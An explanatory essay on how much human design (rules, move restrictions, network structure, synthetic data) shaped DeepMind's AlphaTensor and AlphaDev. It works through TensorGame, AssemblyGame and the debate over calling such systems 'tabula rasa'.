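# Human priors built into AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

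## The two systems and the games they played

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built AlphaTensor and AlphaDev to search for faster algorithms. AlphaTensor, presented in October 2022, searches for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. AlphaDev, presented in June 2023, searches for short, fast programs that sort a few numbers. Both systems treat the search as a single-player game, and both learned to play it with a version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself.

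*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) and *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) both say that their system made its discoveries "from scratch", without human solutions to copy. But before any learning began, people chose the goal and the rules, ruled out some moves, fitted the networks to the symmetries of the problem, generated training examples by program and, in some variants, supplied a working solution to start from. A prior is anything people build into a system beforehand that makes some solutions easier to reach than others. To judge how much these priors contributed, one has to know exactly how the two games work.

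### Learning by playing

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives the standard description for board games. At each step the agent receives a state, chooses an action, and gets back a new state and a reward. In chess the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward comes only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The agent has to learn a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. It usually also learns a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. Unlike a program in supervised learning, which studies examples labelled with the correct answers, the agent is never told which moves were right.

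Chess and Go have far too many positions to store in a table, so modern systems approximate both functions with a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable weights. Good play also requires looking ahead, which AlphaZero does with Monte Carlo tree search. This procedure grows a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps. It first moves down the existing tree, choosing a promising move at each position. It then adds a new position at the bottom and estimates how good that position is, which early programs did by playing random moves to the end of the game. Finally, it uses the result to update the count of visits and wins at every position along the path.

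The choice in the first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the search has hardly tried. A common rule gives move *j* the score

w_j / n_j + C √(ln n / n_j)

where w_j counts its wins, n_j its visits, n the visits to the position above it, and C is a constant. Plaat works a small case with C = 1. Two moves have had one trial each, and the first won while the second lost. The first scores 1 + 0.83 = 1.83 and the second 0 + 0.83 = 0.83, so the search tries the first again. As its visits pile up its bonus shrinks, and sooner or later the neglected move gets another turn.

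AlphaZero puts a neural network inside this search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues explained in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that the network takes a position and returns a list of move probabilities **p** and a number v, its forecast of the result. The probabilities steer the search towards plausible moves, and the forecast replaces the random playout. When the search stops, the visit counts for the available moves are converted into a second list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because it incorporates look-ahead.

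The gap between the two lists is what drives the training. The weights θ start at random values, so the first games are random play. The program plays a game against itself, searches before every move and picks moves according to **π**. At the end the rules of the game supply the true result z. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts, the second pulls the network's immediate guess towards the result of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets. Silver and colleagues reported that a chess program trained this way, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules, overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips.

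The loop doesn't strictly require an opponent. If the score from a single-player game replaces z, the same method can search for anything a player can build move by move and a computer can grade. DeepMind's two later systems, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, depend on this.

### TensorGame

Take two 2×2 matrices and number the entries of each row by row, so that a₁ and a₂ form the top row of the first and a₃ and a₄ the bottom row. The schoolbook rule gives the four entries of the product:

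c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃  
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄  
c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃  
c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

That takes eight multiplications and four additions. The same information fits into a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. This one is 4×4×4, with one dimension each for the a's, the b's and the c's. A cell holds 1 if the product of its a and its b appears in the formula for its c, and 0 otherwise. The first formula puts a 1 at (a₁, b₁, c₁) and another at (a₂, b₃, c₁). The other three formulas add two each, so eight of the 64 cells hold 1. The table describes matrix multiplication itself, so it stays the same whatever numbers the matrices contain.

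This tensor is the opening position of TensorGame, the game that Fawzi and colleagues designed. In each move the player writes down three lists of four numbers, **u**, **v** and **w**. Together they define a simple (rank-one) tensor whose cell (i, j, k) holds the product uᵢvⱼw_k, and the game subtracts it from the table. The aim is to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move also has a meaning as a piece of an algorithm. It stands for one multiplication,

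m = (u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + u₃a₃ + u₄a₄)(v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + v₃b₃ + v₄b₄)

and **w** states how much of m to add to each of the four outputs. Once the table is empty, the moves add up exactly to the original tensor, so the corresponding multiplications give the right product for every pair of matrices. The number of moves is the number of multiplications. The smallest number that can ever suffice is the rank of the tensor.

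The schoolbook method is a game of eight moves. Every list in it contains a single 1, and each move clears one cell. According to *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016), the German mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1968 to prove that nobody could do better, and began with the 2×2 case because he expected the proof to be hard. He instead found a method with seven multiplications, which he published in 1969. The table below shows this method as a game, with the seven products as given in *Laderman matrix multiplication algorithm can be constructed using Strassen algorithm* (2017).

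| Move | Multiplication | **u** | **v** | **w** | Non-zero cells left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 12 |
| 2 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 12 |
| 3 | (−a₁ + a₃)(b₁ + b₂) | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 12 |
| 4 | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 10 |
| 5 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 6 |
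| 6 | a₄(−b₁ + b₃) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 7 | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0 |

Each list in the first move has a 1 in the first and fourth places, so the simple tensor has ones in the eight cells that combine a₁ or a₄, b₁ or b₄, and c₁ or c₄. Subtracting it clears the two of those cells that held a 1, (a₁, b₁, c₁) and (a₄, b₄, c₄), and changes the other six from 0 to −1. With the six original ones that remain, the table now has twelve non-zero cells, up from eight. By the most obvious measure the player is further from the end, and two more moves do not reduce the count. A player who cleared as many cells as possible at every turn would settle for the schoolbook method. To find Strassen's, a player needs some way to recognise that a table with more non-zero cells can be closer to the end, and the value estimate and the look-ahead are meant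 to provide it.

Each move subtracts one point, however tidy it leaves the table, and a game that reaches the move limit with the table unfinished receives a further penalty. People choose in advance a small set of values for the entries of the lists, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Even so, most of the interesting matrix sizes allow more than 10¹² moves per turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to every legal move, but AlphaTensor has too many moves for that, so its network proposes a sample and the search considers only those. Fawzi and colleagues trained a single agent on all matrix sizes up to 5×5, drawing a size at random for each game, and training took about a week.

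Saving one multiplication in eight may look like a meagre return, especially as Strassen's method needs 18 additions where the schoolbook needs four, a count that *Tensor rank of the direct sum of two copies of 2×2 matrix* (2022) gives. The gain comes from repetition. In Strassen's products a combination of a's always stands to the left of a combination of b's, so the formulas still hold when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. Suppose that some method multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications. Cut two large N×N matrices into n×n grids of blocks, and the method asks for R products of blocks that are N/n wide. Cut those blocks in the same way, and it asks for R² products of blocks that are N/n² wide. After log_n N rounds the blocks have shrunk to single numbers, and the count stands at

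R^(log_n N) = N^(log_n R)

Adding two blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them, so for large matrices the extra additions change the total only by a constant factor. *Tensor Rank and Complexity* (2020) uses this argument to derive the link between rank and the number of operations. For n = 2, the exponent is 3 when R = 8 and about 2.81 when R = 7. For matrices of 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds of the schoolbook method take 8¹⁰ multiplications, or about 1.07 billion, and ten rounds of Strassen's take 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

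Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method with 47, which lowers the exponent from about 2.81 to 2.778. This method is for modular arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found thousands of new methods that use 49 multiplications but none that use fewer. Its best-known result in ordinary arithmetic is for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) report in their announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, that the school method needs 100 multiplications, the best method found by humans needs 80, and AlphaTensor's needs 76. AlphaTensor's figures were records as of October 2022, and other search methods have since beaten some of them.

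### AssemblyGame

AlphaDev's game uses programs instead of tensors. Programmers mostly write in languages such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into assembly, a list of elementary instructions for the processor. The processor keeps the values it is working on in a small number of very fast storage locations called registers, and keeps everything else in memory. A typical assembly program copies values from memory into registers, works on them there and copies the results back.

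A small sorting program consists almost entirely of three kinds of instruction. The instruction *mov A, B* copies the value in A to B. The instruction *cmp* compares two values and records the result. A conditional move such as *cmovg* copies a value only if the last comparison came out as "greater". Assembly also has jumps, which send the processor to another place in the program and so create branches. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) explains that people who care about speed avoid branches because a modern processor starts later instructions before it has finished earlier ones. At a branch, it has to predict which way the program will go, and after a wrong prediction it must discard the work and begin again. A branchless program avoids this delay because it runs the same instructions in the same order whatever the input.

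The best human designs for sorting a fixed, small number of items are branchless and follow a sorting network, a plan that fixes in advance which positions to compare and in what order. In diagrams, each value travels along a wire, and a comparator connecting two wires swaps their values if they are in the wrong order. Three comparators can sort the values in positions A, B and C by comparing B with C, then A with C, then A with B. Starting from 3, 2, 1, the first gives 3, 1, 2, the second gives 2, 1, 3 and the third gives 1, 2, 3.

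In assembly, a comparator takes four instructions: a *mov* to keep a spare copy of one value, a *cmp*, and two conditional moves that swap the values if needed (see the annotated listings in Neri, 2023, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*). A program that sorts three numbers therefore needs three instructions to load them, twelve for its three comparators and three to store the results, 18 in total. That was the human benchmark for the routine known as sort 3.

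In AssemblyGame, the player starts with an empty program and appends one instruction per move. The state consists of the program so far and the contents of registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. A game for two numbers might go as follows, where M1 and M2 are memory locations, P, Q and R are registers, and the test input is 2, 1.

| Move | Instruction | P | Q | R | Memory |
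|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mov M1, P | 2 | – | – | 2, 1 |
| 2 | mov M2, Q | 2 | 1 | – | 2, 1 |
| 3 | mov P, R | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | cmp Q, P | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2, 1 |
| 5 | cmovg Q, P | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2, 1 |
| 6 | cmovg R, Q | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2, 1 |
| 7 | mov P, M1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| 8 | mov Q, M2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |

On the other possible input, 1, 2, the comparison does not give "greater", so the two conditional moves do nothing and the program writes the numbers back as they were. The eight instructions therefore sort both inputs. However, memory does not change during the first six moves of the game, and a single missing move can make the final result wrong. Without the sixth move, on the input 2, 1, Q still holds a 1 when the program writes its results, and memory ends up as 1, 1.

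After each move, Mankowitz and colleagues ran the program on all the test inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones. The reward combined correctness with speed, measured by either the program's length or its latency, the time it takes to run on a real machine. As in AlphaZero, a network proposed moves and predicted the final score, tree search explored possible later moves, and finished games became training data. Training took two days at most.

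For sort 3, AlphaDev produced a program of 17 instructions, one fewer than the benchmark. The saving comes from what Mankowitz and colleagues named the swap move. After the first comparator, B is no larger than C. The other two comparators must put the smallest of A, B and C first, and the standard program does this by finding the smaller of A and C and then comparing it with B. Since B is no larger than C, the smaller of A and B is already the smallest of the three. According to an explanation on Stack Exchange, the instruction removed is the one that stored the smaller of A and C. For sort 5, AlphaDev needed 42 instructions against the benchmark's 46, and for sort 4 it tied with the benchmark at 28.

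Mankowitz and colleagues also applied AlphaDev to variable sorts, routines that accept any number of items up to a limit. These routines need branches, so a shorter program is not always faster. Rewarding AlphaDev for shorter programs cut the routine for up to five items from 115 instructions to 63. When the reward was based on measured running time instead, the new routines for up to three, four and five items ran about 4 to 6 per cent faster than the human-written ones.

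The fixed sorts went into everyday use well before the paper appeared. The C++ library in LLVM, an open-source collection of compilers and related tools, includes a standard sorting function that repeatedly calls routines for three, four and five items. On 24 January 2022, in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, the DeepMind engineer Gelmi (2022) proposed replacing the whole-number versions of those routines with ones generated by reinforcement learning. The change entered the library on 8 April 2022, according to Klauser's (2022) notice. A clean-up in August 2024 kept the branchless small sorts, according to LLVM's change log.

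The library received C++ code that Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind had reverse-engineered from AlphaDev's assembly. For sort 5, they chose a version with 43 instructions over the record 42 because it gave more efficient C++. They reported gains of up to 70 per cent on sequences of five items and about 1.7 per cent on sequences of more than 250,000. They credit these gains partly to the swap move and partly to the branchless form of the code, which human-made sorting networks already had.

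## What "from scratch" and "tabula rasa" mean

DeepMind's researchers used "from scratch" to mean several things. Mankowitz and colleagues trained the AlphaDev agent from scratch, meaning its network had no prior training. They also wrote that AlphaDev builds a program from scratch each time it plays, which means only that each game starts with an empty program. They wrote, too, that it discovered sorting algorithms from scratch, which is a claim about where the results came from. Even with an untrained network and an empty program, the results could still depend largely on choices made by the people who designed the game.

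Fawzi and colleagues likewise wrote that AlphaTensor "discovers from scratch" many correct algorithms. In their announcement, they wrote more precisely that training began "without any knowledge about existing matrix multiplication algorithms". That wording does not exclude other kinds of knowledge, and they described a network with "problem-specific inductive biases" as crucial. The design of such a network favours certain kinds of solution before training begins.

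Nature Asia's bilingual press summary of the AlphaDev paper, *人工知能を使ってソートアルゴリズムの処理速度を高める*, makes the broader claim that AlphaDev can find new algorithms "without needing any problem-specific training". Read literally, this is wrong, since AlphaDev trained on the sorting game. The summary also quotes a commentary by the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama, who wrote that AlphaDev needs no guidance from training examples. This is accurate for the version that starts with an empty program. His statement that it works "without any previous knowledge of the problem" is too strong, because its designers had to supply the correct output for every test input.

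"Tabula rasa", Latin for a blank slate, is a stronger phrase than "from scratch". Applied to machines, it usually means that a system starts learning with only the rules and the goal, without human examples or strategy. Fawzi and colleagues used the phrase for AlphaZero's results in board games but did not apply it to AlphaTensor. The phrase came into this line of work in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs. AlphaGo Zero skipped that step, and Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that it "began as a blank slate, knowing only the rules of Go".

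### DeepMind's own lists

The AlphaGo Zero team described the program in the title of their 2017 paper as mastering Go "without human knowledge". In the paper, they qualified this by listing the domain knowledge they had built in. They counted anything that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same general type. Silver and colleagues published a similar list for AlphaZero two months later.

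| Knowledge built in | AlphaGo Zero (Go only) | AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Effects of moves, legal moves, scoring | The same, plus details such as castling and promotion |
| Layout of the network's input | A 19×19 grid, like the board | A grid that matches each board |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | Used | Not used |
| Symmetry between the two colours | Board shown from the side of the player to move | Same treatment, but not a separate item on the list |
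| Limit on the length of a game | 722 moves | A maximum based on typical games; overlong chess and shogi games count as draws |
| Typical number of legal moves | Not on the list | Sets the amount of random exploration |

The most instructive difference is the use of rotations and reflections. Rotating a Go board by a quarter turn or reflecting it gives an equivalent position, so every position has eight versions. AlphaGo Zero's designers trained the network on all eight and, during the search, gave it a randomly chosen version of each position. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. Silver and colleagues wanted one algorithm for all three games, so they dropped both uses of symmetry, even for Go.

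AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Plaat treats the two programs as nearly the same and finds it interesting that the one without symmetries did slightly better. But Silver and colleagues had also changed how new versions of the network replaced old ones, stopped tuning the search for each game, and trained on thousands of specialised chips, so the match was not an ablation, an experiment that removes a single component and measures the loss. The result shows that a Go program can do without the symmetries, but not how much extra training it needs without them.

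Silver and colleagues ran a cleaner test on another item. For chess, AlphaZero's output normally follows the layout of the board. The network picks the square of the piece to move, then one of 73 kinds of movement from that square. When they replaced this human-designed layout with a plain list of all possible moves, training was slightly slower and the final strength almost identical.

DeepMind then removed a larger piece of built-in knowledge, the use of the rules in look-ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. AlphaZero's search had used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a neural network for all of this. The network turns the current position into a list of numbers and learns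 how a move should change them, so that it can predict the reward, the best next moves and the likely result without reproducing the actual board. It also learns to avoid illegal moves during look-ahead, because such moves never occur in the games it trains on.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In real games, however, the game software still supplied the legal moves for the position on the board and the final result. The designers also used their knowledge of the rules to choose the network's input. In chess, they gave it the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws, because a game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without progress.

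### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to the blank-slate description soon after AlphaZero appeared. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, starts with a definition. He treats the abilities of any agent, living or artificial, as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge, and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, a would be close to zero (perhaps only a rule for adjusting the network after a reward), and everything else would come from e.

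Marcus next argues that DeepMind's programs are far from this. People built in the rules, the layout of the board, and Monte Carlo tree search, which is both an algorithm and a way of representing a game as branching possibilities. They also gave the network convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detector at every point of the board, so the network can recognise a shape in one corner after learning it in another. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution or an equivalent learned as well with a comparable amount of training.

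AlphaZero's own results somewhat weaken the point about convolution. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that convolution suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and depend on neighbouring points. It suits chess and shogi less well, since a chess queen, for example, can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still became superhuman at both, so a close match between network and game cannot be essential. But Silver and colleagues reported no version without convolution, so Marcus's challenge remains unanswered in these games.

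Turning to who made the choices, Marcus points out that most of the seventeen people behind AlphaGo Zero knew Go very well, and that one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. He takes the lack of rotations in AlphaZero's chess program as another sign of human judgement, since people must have decided which game should have them. This example is weaker than he suggests, because AlphaZero did not use rotations in Go either.

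To show that the built-in parts matter, Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with the program that DeepMind trained on Atari video games in 2015. That program was closer to a blank slate because it had no rules, no tree search, no extra training data made from symmetries, and no special representation of each game beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus assumes that it could not have mastered Go and concludes that AlphaGo's superior play came partly from its additional structure. This is the weakest step in his argument because he had no experiment to cite, though he suspected that DeepMind had tried the program on Go, failed and not reported it.

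Better evidence came from MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version without search on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, using a standard method that learns the value of each action directly. It learned much more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score. The result covers only one game, but it supports Marcus's view that tree search accounted for much of the performance.

Marcus also makes an argument that does not depend on DeepMind's programs. According to the 1996 No Free Lunch theorem, no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Any finite set of experiences fits many possible rules, and a learner needs some built-in tendency to prefer one of them. So a can never be zero, and a literal blank slate could not learn anything. Some people reply that evolution built these tendencies into animals and that evolution is itself a kind of learning. Marcus answers that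 this stretches the word "learning" to cover every kind of change over time, including the formation of rocks.

Marcus is right that human knowledge remained in the programs, as DeepMind's own lists confirm. His prediction that DeepMind would probably do worse if it removed more of that knowledge is less well supported. MuZero removed the rules from the search without losing playing strength, but it kept tree search and convolution, the two components he considered most important.

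### The case for general methods

The best-known defence of building in as little as possible is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues from the history of artificial intelligence that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps in the short term but later stops helping and even gets in the way. In his account, the breakthrough then comes from people who use search and learning on a much larger scale.

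His examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, and a 1970s speech recognition competition in which statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. He concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can discover knowledge.

Marcus and Sutton disagree about AlphaZero largely because they classify its components differently. Marcus considers tree search built-in machinery, so he sees AlphaZero as proof of the value of innate structure. Sutton sees the same program as proof of the value of doing without human knowledge, because he considers search one of the two great general methods. The AlphaGo Zero team's criterion favours Sutton's classification, since switching from Go to chess doesn't require replacing the tree search.

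They also disagree on a factual question, whether built-in knowledge keeps its value as computers become more powerful. The history of the fields Sutton picks supports him, but his claim is about the long run, and he grants that human knowledge always helps at first. Even if he is right, human priors could have made a large difference in training runs as short as AlphaTensor's and AlphaDev's, which took about a week at most.

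David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has since focused less on how a system starts and more on how it improves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that an agent should learn mostly from data it generates by acting, because imitating people cannot take it beyond what people already know. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It first trained on about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more through its own attempts. Silver and Sutton accept that AlphaProof did not start as a blank slate, and they expect a small amount of human data to make a large amount of independent learning possible.

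Silver and Sutton object more strongly to human judgement in the reward. If an expert rates an agent's action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent cannot learn to prefer good actions that the expert underrates. They therefore want rewards that measure consequences, such as an exam result or the strength of a material. They also concede that agents in the AlphaZero tradition did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Marcus had made much the same point about the limits of board games.

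The older dispute continues, however. In a lecture covered by Physics World, Silver showed a video of a baby picking up and putting down toys to illustrate how a machine might learn. Marcus had used babies to argue the opposite, citing studies which suggest that infants are born with some ability to keep track of objects. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now betting on his side of the argument. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, it is valued at $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

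### Five kinds of human input

Marcus's four variables were meant for minds in general, and five categories work better for sorting what people put into AlphaTensor and AlphaDev. Marcus's k, for example, would cover both the rules of TensorGame and a finished multiplication method, which are very different things to give a program that is looking for such methods.

A system needs a specification of the task before it can learn anything. The specification defines what a position is, what each move does, when the game is over and how to score it.

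A restriction removes options that the task permits. AlphaTensor's designers allowed only a few small numbers in its moves, although matrix multiplication works with any numbers. A restriction makes the search smaller but may also remove the best solution.

Structure makes some solutions easier to find without excluding any. It includes the network's design, the search procedure and any use of symmetry. Some structure is general, such as the tree search that AlphaZero used in all three of its games, and some is specific to one problem, such as using the rotational symmetry of a Go board.

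Examples are solved problems in the training data. People may have solved them, as with the amateur games that early versions of AlphaGo imitated, or a program may have generated them with their answers. The games that an agent plays during training do not count as human input, because they are the agent's own experience.

A starting solution is a correct answer that people supply for a search to improve. It differs from an example, which changes what the network has learned. If the search finds nothing better, those people still have a working program.

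### Hard cases

The rules of a game such as Go are human knowledge in the sense that people invented them. The rules have two uses, which MuZero's designers separated. They define success, which every learner needs. They also let a program calculate what would happen after a move it has not made, but a program can learn to do this itself, as MuZero did.

Writing down the rules can also involve decisions. The usual ways of scoring Go do not give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so AlphaGo Zero's designers trained it with a different scoring system that always does. AlphaTensor required much more substantial decisions. Fawzi and colleagues relied on decades of mathematics to restate the problem of multiplying matrices correctly with few multiplications as a game of subtracting tensors. This restatement counts as specification,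 but it contains far more human insight than the rules of chess do.

The rules of Go imply that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so telling a program about these symmetries gives it no logically new information. But it saves the program from learning the same thing separately in each of the eight orientations, which is why a known symmetry counts as structure even though it follows from the specification.

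Sutton is not entirely consistent about symmetries. He lists them among the things people should stop building in, yet he credits modern vision systems with using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are symmetries. The charitable interpretation is that he accepts a few very general ones. AlphaTensor's designers used symmetries specific to matrix multiplication.

The hardest case is a data generator written by experts. AlphaTensor trained partly on synthetic demonstrations, which a program made by choosing an answer first and then constructing the problem it solves. These demonstrations contain no human solutions, but people decided what the generator's answers should look like. Unlike the opponent in self-play, the generator also does not improve as the agent does.

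Silver and Sutton argue that an improving agent soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating data. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Both criticisms concern how far a learner can progress with such data, which is a separate question from where the data came from. Judged by their origin, the demonstrations count as examples, though they don't copy anyone's work.

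### Three readings of "tabula rasa"

The disagreements above leave three defensible standards for a blank slate, and they differ in which inputs they permit.

| Input | Strict reading | Middle reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Only what the agent finds out by acting | Full rules and goal | Full rules and goal |
| Restriction | None | Practical limits, such as a maximum game length | Any |
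| Structure | A minimal rule for learning | General methods, and a layout taken from the rules | Any, including symmetries of the problem |
| Examples | None | None | Only those a program generates without human solutions |
| Starting solutions | None | None | None |

The strict reading of "from scratch" and "tabula rasa" is Marcus's definition of a true blank slate. MuZero doesn't meet it because it has a built-in tree search and convolutional network, and if the No Free Lunch argument is right, no useful learner fully meets it. The definition is still useful as the strict end of a scale because it counts every human contribution.

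The middle reading follows Silver and colleagues, who described AlphaZero as having "no domain knowledge except the game rules". On this reading, a system qualifies if it could move to another problem once someone had swapped the rules and the layout that goes with them. DeepMind called both AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero tabula rasa, but only AlphaZero meets this test. AlphaGo Zero narrowly fails because it uses rotations and reflections of the Go board.

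Under the loose reading, the only requirement is that the system had no access to solutions that people had already found. People may shape the moves, the network and the training data as much as they like, provided that they do not supply an answer. Fawzi and colleagues' wording for AlphaTensor fits this reading, since it rules out only knowledge of existing algorithms.

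## Action spaces: the moves people allowed

The designers of AlphaTensor and AlphaDev removed most of the moves that lead away from good solutions. In its game, each system could use only a small part of what matrix multiplication or a real processor permits. This may make a good solution easier to find, even for a system that has never seen a human one.

### Whole numbers in TensorGame

An entry in a TensorGame move could mathematically be 0.37 or the square root of 2, but Fawzi and colleagues allowed only entries from a fixed set, F. For ordinary arithmetic F contained −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and for modular arithmetic 0 and 1. Multiplying by one of these numbers does not count towards the score, since doubling a number only means adding it to itself.

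The researchers chose whole numbers for F because they wanted exact methods. An older approach, continuous optimisation, lets the entries take any decimal value and adjusts them gradually until the remaining table is nearly zero. Computers store decimals to a limited number of digits, so a program cannot easily tell a table of zeros from one with tiny errors. Someone then has to round the entries to exact values and check that the method still works. With whole numbers, every subtraction is exact, and the player wins the game only when every cell is 0.

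Whole numbers also make the results more general, because a method that uses only whole numbers works in any system where one can add, subtract and multiply, including modular arithmetic. A method that needs ½ fails in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and doubling either one gives 0.

### Counting the moves

For n×n matrices a move has 3n² entries, so five allowed values give 5^(3n²) possible moves and two give 2^(3n²).

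| Matrices | Entries in a move | Moves in ordinary arithmetic | Moves in modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 12 | 244,140,625 | 4,096 |
| 3×3 | 27 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 134,217,728 |
| 4×4 | 48 | 3.6 × 10³³ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5×5 | 75 | 2.6 × 10⁵² | 3.8 × 10²² |

These totals include some duplicates. For example, flipping every sign in two of the three lists leaves the simple tensor unchanged. Counting each group of four duplicates as one move still leaves about 9 × 10³² moves for 4×4 matrices. With five allowed values, the 4×4 game has nearly 5 × 10¹⁴ times as many moves as the 3×3 game. Fawzi and colleagues give this ratio as 10¹⁰, which is correct for three allowed values.

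AlphaZero's chess network outputs 4,672 move probabilities. A network built the same way for the 4×4 game would need 3.6 × 10³³ outputs, which would take a computer about 10¹⁷ years to read at a billion per second.

AlphaTensor's network therefore builds a move in pieces. It picks values for some of the entries, then picks the next ones based on those already chosen, until all three lists are full. Fawzi and colleagues had the network sample 32 moves at each new position. For most of the training, the search ran 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation adds at most one new position, so the search gained at most 25,600 new proposals per move.

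The network could in principle output any move, so sampling doesn't forbid any. But in practice, a good move will never enter the search if the network gives it a very low probability.

### The limit of 125 moves

A TensorGame player could go on forever, for instance by repeatedly subtracting a simple tensor and adding it back. Fawzi and colleagues stopped every game after 125 moves. The schoolbook method for 5×5 matrices, the largest they trained on, takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 multiplications, so the limit leaves room for the schoolbook method at every size they trained on, and for any method with fewer multiplications. Even the middle reading of "tabula rasa" permits this kind of practical limit.

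### What F leaves out

F is a more serious restriction because it can exclude the best answer. Suppose that the task is to compute

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂  
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

Two multiplications are enough:

m₁ = (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂)  
m₂ = (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

Multiplying these out gives m₁ = c₁ + c₂ and m₂ = c₁ − c₂, so c₁ = ½m₁ + ½m₂ and c₂ = ½m₁ − ½m₂. The **w** lists must therefore contain ½, which is not in F. Doubling one list and halving another can sometimes remove a fraction, but here the other lists contain only 1 and −1, so halving them creates new fractions. Every method with two multiplications is a rescaled version of this one, so the best possible method with entries from F needs three: a₁b₁, a₂b₂ and (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂). Subtracting the first two from the third gives c₂.

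Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor this same task, along with versions for lists of four and eight numbers, but in arithmetic modulo 17, which uses only the numbers 0 to 16 and returns to 0 after 16. There, 9 serves as ½, because 2 × 9 = 18, which equals 1. F contained all 17 numbers, so it excluded nothing, and AlphaTensor found the fewest possible multiplications each time.

The largest version of the game had about 3 × 10²⁹ possible moves. Its designers made it manageable by splitting each move into three, so that the player wrote one list at a time. This left about 7 billion options per move but made the games three times as long. Unlike a smaller F, the split didn't remove any solutions.

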